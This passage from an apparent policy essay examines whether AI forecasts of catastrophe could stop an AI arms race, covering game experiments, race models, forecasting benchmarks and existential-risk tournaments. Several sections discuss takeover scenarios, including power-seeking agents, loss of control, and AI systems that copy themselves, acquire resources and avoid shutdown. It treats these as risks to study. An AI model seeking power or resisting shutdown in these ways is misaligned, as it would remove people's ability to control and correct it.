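| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The break occurred roughly where the theory predicted. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same sessions, so they should not count as a replication.

A forecaster might narrow the range of possible thresholds only after negotiations have begun. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Each group had to collect a threshold amount of money, or its players each lost 90 percent of what remained in their accounts. Some groups knew that the threshold was 120 dollars. The others began with a range of 0 to 240 dollars,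 and some received a narrower range halfway through. The researchers counted how many groups collected at least 120 dollars.

Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold reached this amount, but only three of the ten that stayed uncertain throughout did. The number rose to four with a warning that narrowed the range to between 84 and 156 dollars, and to seven with one that narrowed it to between 108 and 132. With so few groups, the difference between three and seven could easily be chance, although the narrower warning clearly increased contributions in the second half of the game. Only two of the ten groups given the narrower warning collected the 132 dollars needed to be certain of avoiding the loss.

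For AI, the threshold would be the level of capability at which people lose control of agents. This issue doesn't arise in the two-state game because each state either races or doesn't, whereas real states choose how far to go. If the dangerous level could lie anywhere in a wide range, each further step adds a little risk for everyone and gives a definite advantage to the state that takes it. Even with an accurate forecast that a race carries a 20 percent risk, states would not know where to stop. They would need to know fairly precisely where the danger begins, and an honest predictor without enough data could only give them a wide range.

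Replacing ignorance with well-founded probabilities may not be enough. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024) reports that in some experiments groups did better when they knew the probabilities of the possible thresholds than when they knew nothing about them. Other experiments found no significant effect.

These games can show very little about how states would behave. The players were mostly students with small sums at stake, and they had no voters or companies to answer to. Their pledges were not binding, whereas states can sign treaties with inspections and penalties. A player who held back chips saved money but gained no power over the others, so the games leave out the rivalry that drives an arms race. The experimenters also set the odds, so the players had no reason to doubt them. The experiments therefore test whether people cooperate once they believe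 a forecast, but not whether they would believe it.

A restriction on agents might also be more fragile than cooperation in the laboratory. Both of the groups that failed in the 2012 experiment despite knowing the threshold failed because one player gave far less than they had pledged. The other players could in principle have made up the shortfall with extra chips, but if one state builds a dangerous agent, other states cannot make up for it by restraining themselves more.

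### Forecasts that speed up the race

Better information can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

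With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give these risks:

| What teams know | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% |

Teams that know nothing about their capabilities have little reason to take risks. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take them, since it will probably lose otherwise. When all capabilities are public, even a very strong leader will cut safety if it sees a rival close behind. Public information can be safer than private information when teams are less hostile to each other and taking risks matters more than skill.

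The teams in this model all know how likely a disaster is at each level of safety and are uncertain only about who is ahead, so the result is not an argument against forecasting the danger itself. But a predictor that could forecast when agents will become dangerous could probably also estimate how close each laboratory is to building them. Publishing those estimates might start the kind of race the forecast was meant to prevent.

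Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that this result depends on how much a small lead matters. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. If luck matters more, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private, because a state gains less by cutting safety, and states compete less when they can see that their capabilities are far apart.

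The missile race of the 1950s shows how false beliefs can do harm. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile production, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States rapidly built its own. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had only four. A trusted estimate might have prevented some of this build-up, but the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, most of them added after it learned the truth.

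Accurate forecasts can speed up a race too. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had fallen enough that the United States could forecast how long a bomb would take. It then greatly increased spending on the Manhattan Project, to 0.4 percent of national income by 1944. The project's physicists also calculated that a bomb was unlikely to ignite the atmosphere and went ahead with the test, although some remained worried until it was over.

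Forecasts of AI catastrophe have a similar problem, because agents that could take control from humanity would have to be extremely powerful. Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state has a motive to race only if it knows that superintelligence could give it a decisive military advantage. Officials who expect future AI to be only slightly better than today's have little reason to fear it or compete for it. Convincing them of the danger might give them reason to do both.

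In the two-state game, a state does better by racing against a restrained rival when the risk p is below (W − 4)/(W + 100), where W is the payoff to a lone racer. Suppose a government first expects a payoff of 10 and a risk of 2 percent. A forecast then convinces it that the risk is 20 percent, but also that the winner would dominate the world, which raises the payoff to 40. The threshold rises from 5.5 percent to about 26 percent, so the government still races, although it now believes the risk is ten times as high.

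The forecast may also make falling behind look worse. If the prize stays at 10 and the risk at 20 percent, but a state expects −50 instead of −5 from being left behind, the confidence it needs in its rival's restraint rises from 26 to 72 percent. Roussel and colleagues find that certainty about whether superintelligence can be built also encourages racing. In their formulas, doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the harm needed to make a mutual pause stable from about 1.6 to about 0.8 times the value of a safe win. A forecast that removed doubt about whether superintelligence was possible would raise the harm needed.

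A high enough risk can still outweigh a very large prize. At a risk of 20 percent, racing is worthwhile for a lone racer only if the prize exceeds 30, and at 60 percent only if it exceeds 160. The prize also depends on whether the winning state would control its agents, because a state that lost control of them would gain nothing from their power. Officials would need a separate forecast of whether the winner would keep control.

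## How accurate AI forecasters are, and why forecasts of AI catastrophe stay disputed

Nobody can yet score a Scientist AI, but researchers have scored hundreds of other AI forecasters. The best of them now do about as well as the best human forecasters on questions about the next few weeks or months. It is much less clear that a good record on such questions is a reason to trust a forecast of catastrophe.

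### How scoring works

Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives 80 percent to an event that happens and 30 percent to one that doesn't. The squared gaps are 0.04 and 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.065. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

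If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster announces q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first part comes from chance, which no forecaster can avoid, and the second is the penalty for getting the probability wrong. The penalty is zero only when q equals p, so a forecaster who wants a good score should report the probability they believe. But the penalty is tiny for unlikely events. If the true probability is 5 percent and the forecast is 10 percent, the penalty is 0.0025 per question. If the true probability is 0.1 percent and the forecast is 1 percent, it is less than 0.0001. The leading forecasters' scores differ by 0.01 or 0.02, so the kind of error that would matter most in a forecast of catastrophe barely affects them.

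Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record would be unimpressive if every question were about whether the sun will rise. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with one another. The usual human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with proven records on short-range questions about politics and economics.

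A good Brier score requires both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster who gives 50 percent to every question in a set where half the events happen is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless because they don't show which events are more likely.

### The record up to December 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on two kinds of question. Software generates dataset questions from records such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of armed conflict. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In late 2024 the public's median forecast still ranked above every language model. By October 2025 the models had overtaken the public but still trailed superforecasters. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score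 of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. The gap was 0.017 in spring 2026, when the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that it would close in November.

The gap closed sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the best system, from the company Cassi AI, were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one 41 percent of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15 percent. These results are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a small remaining human lead. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market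 questions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. It objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, in which superforecasters worked mostly alone, though they do better in teams, and seldom updated their forecasts. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the Institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare the scores, which it admits grows less reliable over time. The Institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* add that developers enter so many systems that one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

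The systems may also be largely copying the market prices they are shown. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had received, and none reliably beat it after correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median did not either, so this failing is hardly specific to AI. But it matters for the forecasting reply, because nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction, so no market offers an informed price for it.

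Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids several of these problems by having professionals and AI bots answer the same new questions in the same months and hiding the professionals' answers from the bots. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots. In the table, 0 means equal performance and a negative number means the professionals did better.

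| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. Individual professionals still have an edge, with four of the ten beating every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup in August, a separate contest open to everyone. De Neufville works with one of the AI forecasting companies, but a year earlier thought language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

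Some claims that AI matches superforecasters deserve less weight. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111, but on questions whose answers were already known when the system ran. In its review *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus distrusts such tests because a search tool can return articles written after the event.

Evidence on calibration is thinner. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 prediction-market questions that resolved after their training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, not much better than always answering 50 percent. The paper concludes that models were further behind people in calibration than in overall accuracy. Superforecasters' stated probabilities differ from the true frequencies by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, though on different questions.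 The models tested are a year old, and the systems that now match professional forecasters use far more elaborate methods, so the calibration gap may have narrowed.

Governments could already hire human superforecasters, but a team costs thousands of dollars and takes a few weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). AI makes forecasts of that quality cheap and nearly instant. Parity with superforecasters is not enough for the forecasting reply, though, which depends on a forecaster with more credibility than any human expert has.

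### The tested systems are not pure predictors

None of the leading systems is non-agentic in the forecasting reply's sense. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring Metaculus tournament, runs several research tools in parallel, takes screenshots of web pages and sends questions to commercial language models. Cassi's system writes its own search queries and selects the relevant results. Choosing what to look up is a modest kind of agency, but the models inside these systems have also been trained on human approval and on rewards for completing tasks, which Bengio's design excludes.

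Metaculus also runs simpler bots. Each receives a question and a news summary, writes out its reasoning and gives a probability. While forecasting, such a bot is close to a predictor, although a company trained its model as a chatbot or an agent. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of these simple bots reached the top ten, and only one reached the top 20. Better research tools seem to be part of the reason. This somewhat supports Gwern's argument that a system that can choose its own data will outperform one that can't.

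A Scientist AI could be given the results of someone else's research, so it might keep this advantage. But the forecasting record of Cassi's system doesn't carry over to a system trained differently. A government that wants a forecaster with both a proven record and no hidden goals currently has to choose between the two.

### From ordinary questions to a single catastrophe

Suppose a predictor gives 5 percent to each of many unrelated events that in fact happen 10 percent of the time. An auditor wants a test that will catch this error with probability 80 percent, and that will wrongly accuse a well-calibrated predictor only 5 percent of the time. A standard approximation gives the number of resolved questions that the auditor needs:

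n ≈ (1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90))² / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 149.

On about 150 questions with a stated probability of 5 percent, seven or eight of the events would happen if the predictor were calibrated, and about 15 would happen if the true rate were 10 percent. Testing smaller probabilities takes far more questions, about 1,600 to tell a true rate of 1 percent from a stated 0.5 percent.

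An AI could easily score 150 such questions. But there are no resolved cases of human extinction, and there can never be a useful one, because anyone alive to score the forecast will record that extinction did not happen. The auditor has to assume that a predictor whose 5 percent forecasts are accurate for elections and company earnings is also accurate when it forecasts a 5 percent chance of losing control of AI.

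Forecasters can learn to predict elections from hundreds of earlier ones, but a forecast of AI catastrophe rests on causal reasoning about events without precedent. An excellent record on elections could therefore come from a skill that matters little for forecasting catastrophe. The mathematics of Scientist AI does not solve this problem, because its calibration result holds only as data and computing power grow without limit. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) raises the same problem for human forecasting tournaments, since feedback about existential risk comes slowly and good proxies for the final outcome are hard to find.

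AI forecasters seem to be less accurate on conditional questions, which are the kind a government needs answered when deciding on a restriction. Alexander reports that around November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions, including how a party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Researchers expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

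Forecasts of what a policy would cause are even harder to check, because we can observe only what happened under the policy a country chose. The Institute is therefore running tests in Freeciv, an open version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they can measure the decision's effect and compare it with the AI's forecast. Skill in the game might not extend to real states, but researchers would at least learn whether an AI can tell causes from correlations.

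Forecasters are unusually bad at predicting the progress of AI itself. According to Alexander, the best people and the best AI systems have underestimated it every year. Alexander counts among their failures a forecast from summer 2026, which gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. A long run of failures in the same direction suggests a bias, though a single one proves little. An official could reasonably doubt that forecasters who misjudge how fast agents improve can predict how dangerous those agents will be.

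### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the most careful attempt to forecast such dangers, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects between June and October 2022. Participants first made forecasts privately, then discussed and revised them in teams over several stages, and wrote explanations of their reasoning. The organisers paid for accuracy on short-range questions and gave prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

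For distant events they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will forecast. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these medians:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
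| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The groups' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 differ by a factor of about eight. Finding out by observation which group was right would require watching roughly 100 worlds like this one until 2100.

Months of discussion did little to bring AI experts and superforecasters into agreement. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, said in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), that the experts' median for extinction by 2100 was initially 6 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.5 percent. The experts' median halved, but the superforecasters' also fell, so the ratio only shrank from 12 to 8. Karger warned against reading much into even this change, since news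 during those months may have caused it.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people with money at stake changed their forecasts so little because they looked for evidence that confirmed their views. They suspect participants did this more freely on questions whose answers would never embarrass them. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

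The format may be partly to blame. Participants argued through written comments on a website, often waited a week for a reply, and knew most of their teammates only by username. The expert group was also unusual. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. According to the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The experts' 3 percent is therefore a poor measure of what AI researchers generally believed.

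By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened on four measures of AI progress.

| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
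| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Faster general progress in AI would raise all four results at once, so the table is better read as showing one large mistake about the speed of AI than four separate ones. Both groups made this mistake, but the superforecasters were further off. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 for all four results together, but that calculation is valid only if the results were independent.

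This does not show that the experts were right about extinction. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than if they had simply predicted no change. The Institute also found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-run risk, so a government that trusted only the most accurate participants would still not know which estimate of extinction risk to use.

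Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the disagreement. A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, while the AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent, still six times the superforecasters' estimate.

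Reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasters on how well they predict others' forecasts, was meant to help with questions that nobody can resolve. The forecasters who did best at it gave lower risks. The top fifth of the AI experts had a median of 0.24 percent for extinction, compared with 3 percent for the AI experts overall, but that top fifth contained five people. Superforecasters did well mainly because they could predict one another, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. Predicting a group's opinion is also a different skill from predicting what will happen to the world.

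### Testing the path to catastrophe

A predictor could also earn trust on events that would have to come before a catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the danger into steps that a forecaster can consider one at a time. Carlsmith gave a 65 percent chance that people will be able to build powerful, planning agents by 2070, 80 percent that there will be strong incentives to do so, 40 percent that safe versions will be much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones, and 65 percent that some of these will then seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage. Each probability assumes the earlier steps. Together they give

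0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.135.

Carlsmith's further steps, from that damage to the permanent loss of human control, lowered the overall probability to about 5 percent. Evidence about the early steps will emerge over time, and a predictor that forecast them accurately would deserve more confidence than one tested only on elections. Small errors compound, however, so if each of the four numbers were a tenth too low, the true product would be almost 20 percent. The step from severe damage to permanent loss of control is the hardest to test, and sceptics focus on it most, arguing that people would notice and fight back.

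The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find events that could settle the dispute sooner. It recruited 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 25 percent, and the sceptical group's was 0.1 percent. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thought that by the end they understood each other's arguments well. They then said how they would change their forecasts if various events happened by 2030. Learning the answer to the most informative question would be expected to narrow the gap of about 25 percentage points between the groups by only about 1 point.

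One question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent, but they gave it only a 1 percent chance of happening. To be consistent, they would have to lower their estimate to about 0.09 percent if it didn't happen. They expected to learn almost nothing because they were nearly sure the answer would be no. If AI progress keeps surprising people, the sceptics may learn more from events like this than they expected.

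The two groups agreed on more than their headline numbers show. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group put the chance of a set of terrible outcomes from AI, including extinction, at 40 percent over the next thousand years, and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing, which matters for policy because a government that expects the danger in 300 years has little reason to restrict AI agents now.

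The newest forecasts of AI progress will be easy to check. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the contributors now think that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development a great deal. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, governments will have good reason to listen to them about the speed of AI. But these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and the tournament suggests that people can agree on that and still disagree about the danger.

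### How the wording changes the number

Karger's team also asked several hundred members of the public to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2 percent. The researchers then showed the same people the probabilities of various rare events, such as death by lightning at about 1 in 300,000, and asked again. The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

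The list may have corrected people who had no feeling for small probabilities, or it may have suggested small answers. When the researchers removed the smallest probability from the list in a follow-up, several people chose the new lowest number, perhaps meaning only that extinction was very unlikely. The Institute had not run this experiment on experts or superforecasters when Karger described it. They have more practice with probability, which should protect them somewhat, but even a thousandth of the effect on the public would be enough to change a policy.

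Officials are not obviously better prepared. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a journalist she had to be an optimist about extinction from AI, then put the chance at about 15 percent. That is 40 times the figure the superforecasters reached after months of work. A minister who finds 15 percent reassuring might take an honest forecast of 3 percent as a reason to relax.

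Estimates from large surveys of AI researchers look steadier. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that its 2023 survey gave different respondents three versions of the extinction question, and that each version's median was either 5 or 10 percent. But every version asked for a percentage, so the survey does not test the effect that Karger found. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that asking such questions already promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

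A researcher can ask an AI forecaster the same question in a thousand wordings, as percentages and as odds, without it remembering its earlier answers. If the answers agree, at least the wording is not driving them. This test is harder to run on a human expert, who after answering 5 percent once will probably repeat that number from memory.

### Whether policy needs the number

Published estimates still differ widely. Among those that Hadshar collected, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2120 at 10 percent, while Fodor put the chance of it causing extinction by then at 0.0005 percent. Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, but that can explain only part of a 20,000-fold difference.

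Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on such disagreements in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that does not depend on contested beliefs. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as a car insurer does, or by deriving it from a well-tested theory, as an astronomer can for an asteroid's path. AI catastrophe, in their view, has no suitable past cases and no such theory, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and writing that judgement as a percentage makes it look more precise than it is. They also argue that a good record on ordinary questions does not solve this problem, because scoring barely penalises forecasters who exaggerate rare dangers. They recommend policies that make sense across the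 whole range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

A Scientist AI would partly answer this objection, because outsiders could question each part of its explanation. If many of those parts had passed tests, the explanation would be closer to a theory than an expert's intuition is. But the parts that matter most would still be untested, so Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that the forecast relied on the machine's judgement instead of a human's.

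In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Someone who dismisses AI catastrophe as improbable must therefore show that it is improbable enough to ignore. On this view, uncertainty about the probability favours caution, because nobody can rule out that it is too high to ignore. Bengio takes the same position, telling 80,000 Hours that "even a 1% chance of something going really, really bad" was unacceptable.

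A restriction is worthwhile if the reduction in risk, multiplied by the harm of the catastrophe, exceeds the harm done by the restriction. Suppose the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the restriction. The restriction is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. If it removed most of the danger, it would be worthwhile under both the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent and the experts' estimate of 3 percent, so the government would not need to know which group was right. The tournament gives this argument some support. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among threats to humanity, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

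This is a good answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, but it weakens the forecasting reply. A forecast is useful only if some possible result would change the decision. If a risk of 0.38 percent is already enough to justify restriction, a forecast of 2 percent from a trusted predictor would add nothing to the case. Governments have had estimates well above Price's threshold for years. If they have not acted on them, a lack of accuracy may not be the reason.

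Precaution still needs some lower limit, or a government would have to act on any story with a large enough disaster in it. With a bar of 0.1 percentage points, the public's 2 percent would justify a restriction and its 1 in 30 million would not, so the choice of wording could still decide whether the government acts. The bar also rises with the harm the restriction does. If the catastrophe were only 50 times as harmful as the restriction, the restriction would have to remove 2 percentage points of risk. The experts' estimate could then justify it, but the superforecasters' could not.

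Restriction has dangers of its own. If enforcing a ban carried a 1 percent risk of nuclear war, Bengio's standard would rule out both enforcing the ban and doing nothing. A government would have to compare the two risks, which requires forecasts of what each policy would cause. A trusted predictor could add most to the case for restriction by supplying these forecasts, but AI systems have so far done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and nobody has yet shown how well they forecast causal effects.

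## Experiments on how officials respond to evidence, forecasts and AI advice

An accurate forecast of AI risk reduces the danger only if officials believe it and then change what their governments do. Researchers have tested both steps with officials, mostly mayors, councillors and mid-level staff working on issues far from AI. Many officials changed their beliefs, but fewer changed their policies. Stronger evidence made little difference to whether they changed policy.

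### Whether evidence changes beliefs

In November 2014, researchers in Denmark invited all 2,445 of the country's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 responded. The councillors first said whether they preferred public bodies or private firms to provide public services, a constant dispute in Danish politics. Some later read invented figures for the number of parents satisfied with each of two schools, and said which school had done better. They had to work out the percentages themselves, but only one answer was right, because 84 percent of parents were satisfied at one school and 75 percent at the other. Other councillors did the same exercise with road maintenance.

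When the researchers labelled the two suppliers A and B, about three quarters of councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. When the labels were "public" and "private", councillors whose views fitted the result were right 84 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 38 to 61 percent for those whose views it most contradicted. Politics distorted the councillors' answers about as much as it distorted those of 1,006 ordinary Danes who later took the same survey.

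The researchers expected more evidence to reduce this bias. They gave councillors one, three or five sets of figures on rehabilitation after injuries, all favouring the same provider by about the same margin. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one set of figures to 50 with five. The extra figures mostly helped councillors whose views they already supported. The pattern was not statistically significant when the public provider was better, so it is safer to conclude that more evidence did not reduce the bias than that it increased it. Scientist AI would break its forecast into statements that a doubter can question separately, but a minister with strong views might read a long list of them without changing their mind.

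Officials in Brazil took findings more at face value. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, to estimate what an early childhood programme would achieve in their own municipality. The officials held tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could give some up to see the result of a real trial. On average they gave up tickets worth about 36 dollars. Those who saw a result generally moved their estimates towards it, and moved them further if the study was large, but about a quarter did not change their estimates. The study found little sign that officials bent the findings to fit their existing views, but it had limited statistical power to detect this.

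The difference may arise because the Danish question touched an ideological dispute, while the effect of a childhood programme on test scores probably did not. If so, officials would accept a forecast about AI more easily before restricting AI agents becomes a party issue than afterwards.

Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred large studies and studies from places like their own, but had no preference for experiments over observational research. A forecast of AI catastrophe is not based on a large sample or on a similar case.

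A simple formula describes how far a person moves. If someone expects a programme to have an effect of m, and new evidence puts the effect at y, then

new belief = m + k × (y − m),

where k is 0 for someone who ignores the evidence and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. For normally distributed beliefs and evidence, Bayes' rule gives k = a/(a + b), where a is the variance of the person's belief, a measure of how unsure they are, and b is the variance of the evidence. Someone exactly as unsure as the evidence should move halfway. Someone whose variance is a quarter of the evidence's should move only a fifth of the way.

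In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) measured how 400 people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices updated their beliefs in response to study results. Policymakers made up 21 percent of participants, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants changed their expectations more when a result was better than they expected than when it was worse, and they gave too little weight to how precise it was. After reading six typical studies, a person with both biases would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, where a perfect reasoner would expect 4.1. The biased person would also be too confident, with a 95 percent interval 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. Policymakers started with the highest and most confident expectations, although they were less familiar with the research than the other groups.

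These estimates are rough. Only 55 percent of the values of k fell between 0 and 1, which suggests that many participants may have used some other rule or misunderstood the task, and the neglect of precision was often not statistically significant. If these habits are real, officials who discount bad news would underrate a warning of AI catastrophe, while those who ignore margins of error would give it too much weight, because its margin of error is wide.

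The closest test of how policymakers react to a scientific forecast took place at the 2015 climate summit in Paris. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues questioned 217 policymakers there for *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*. More than half were active negotiators, and eight were heads of delegation. Each gave probabilities for four ranges of global warming by 2100, then saw the major climate models' forecast for a particular emissions path and gave new probabilities for that path. About 19 percent adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, and 61 percent moved towards it, but on the whole the policymakers' answers stayed closer to their starting beliefs than to the models. A group of 140 European business students with similar starting beliefs moved further towards the forecast.

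Active negotiators ended up further from the models than the other policymakers did. They may have been reluctant to depart from their country's negotiating position. They may also have doubted that emissions would follow the stated path, and let that doubt affect their answer even though the question told them to assume the path. Officials could make the same mistake with a conditional forecast about AI. An official asked how likely catastrophe is if states restrict AI agents may partly answer how likely states are to restrict them.

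Some of these problems look easy to reduce. The Paris policymakers' estimates moved closer to the scientific ones when the chart showed each model's estimate as a separate dot instead of only an average and a range. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) found flaws in how 1,894 national security officials judged uncertainty, but two minutes of training improved their performance significantly.

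### From belief to policy

Before they saw the models, the Paris policymakers gave a median probability of 8 percent to warming of less than 2°C. The conference then adopted the goal of keeping warming "well below 2°C". These are consistent because a goal is not a forecast, but officials' expectations are evidently a poor guide to what they will sign.

Hjort and colleagues ran a second trial to test whether evidence would change what mayors did. They randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors at a convention in Brasília and invited them to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38 percent of the invited mayors came. After 15 to 24 months, 32 percent of the municipalities in the comparison group were sending such letters, and attending the session had raised the chance of sending them by 10 percentage points. Because most invited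 mayors did not attend, about four more municipalities sent letters for every hundred mayors invited.

This is good evidence that research can change what a government does, but weaker evidence that the findings themselves persuaded the mayors. Some may only have learned that reminder letters exist, and others might have adopted the policy even if organisers they trusted had recommended it without evidence. The policy was also unusually easy to adopt because it was cheap, simple and likely to bring in money.

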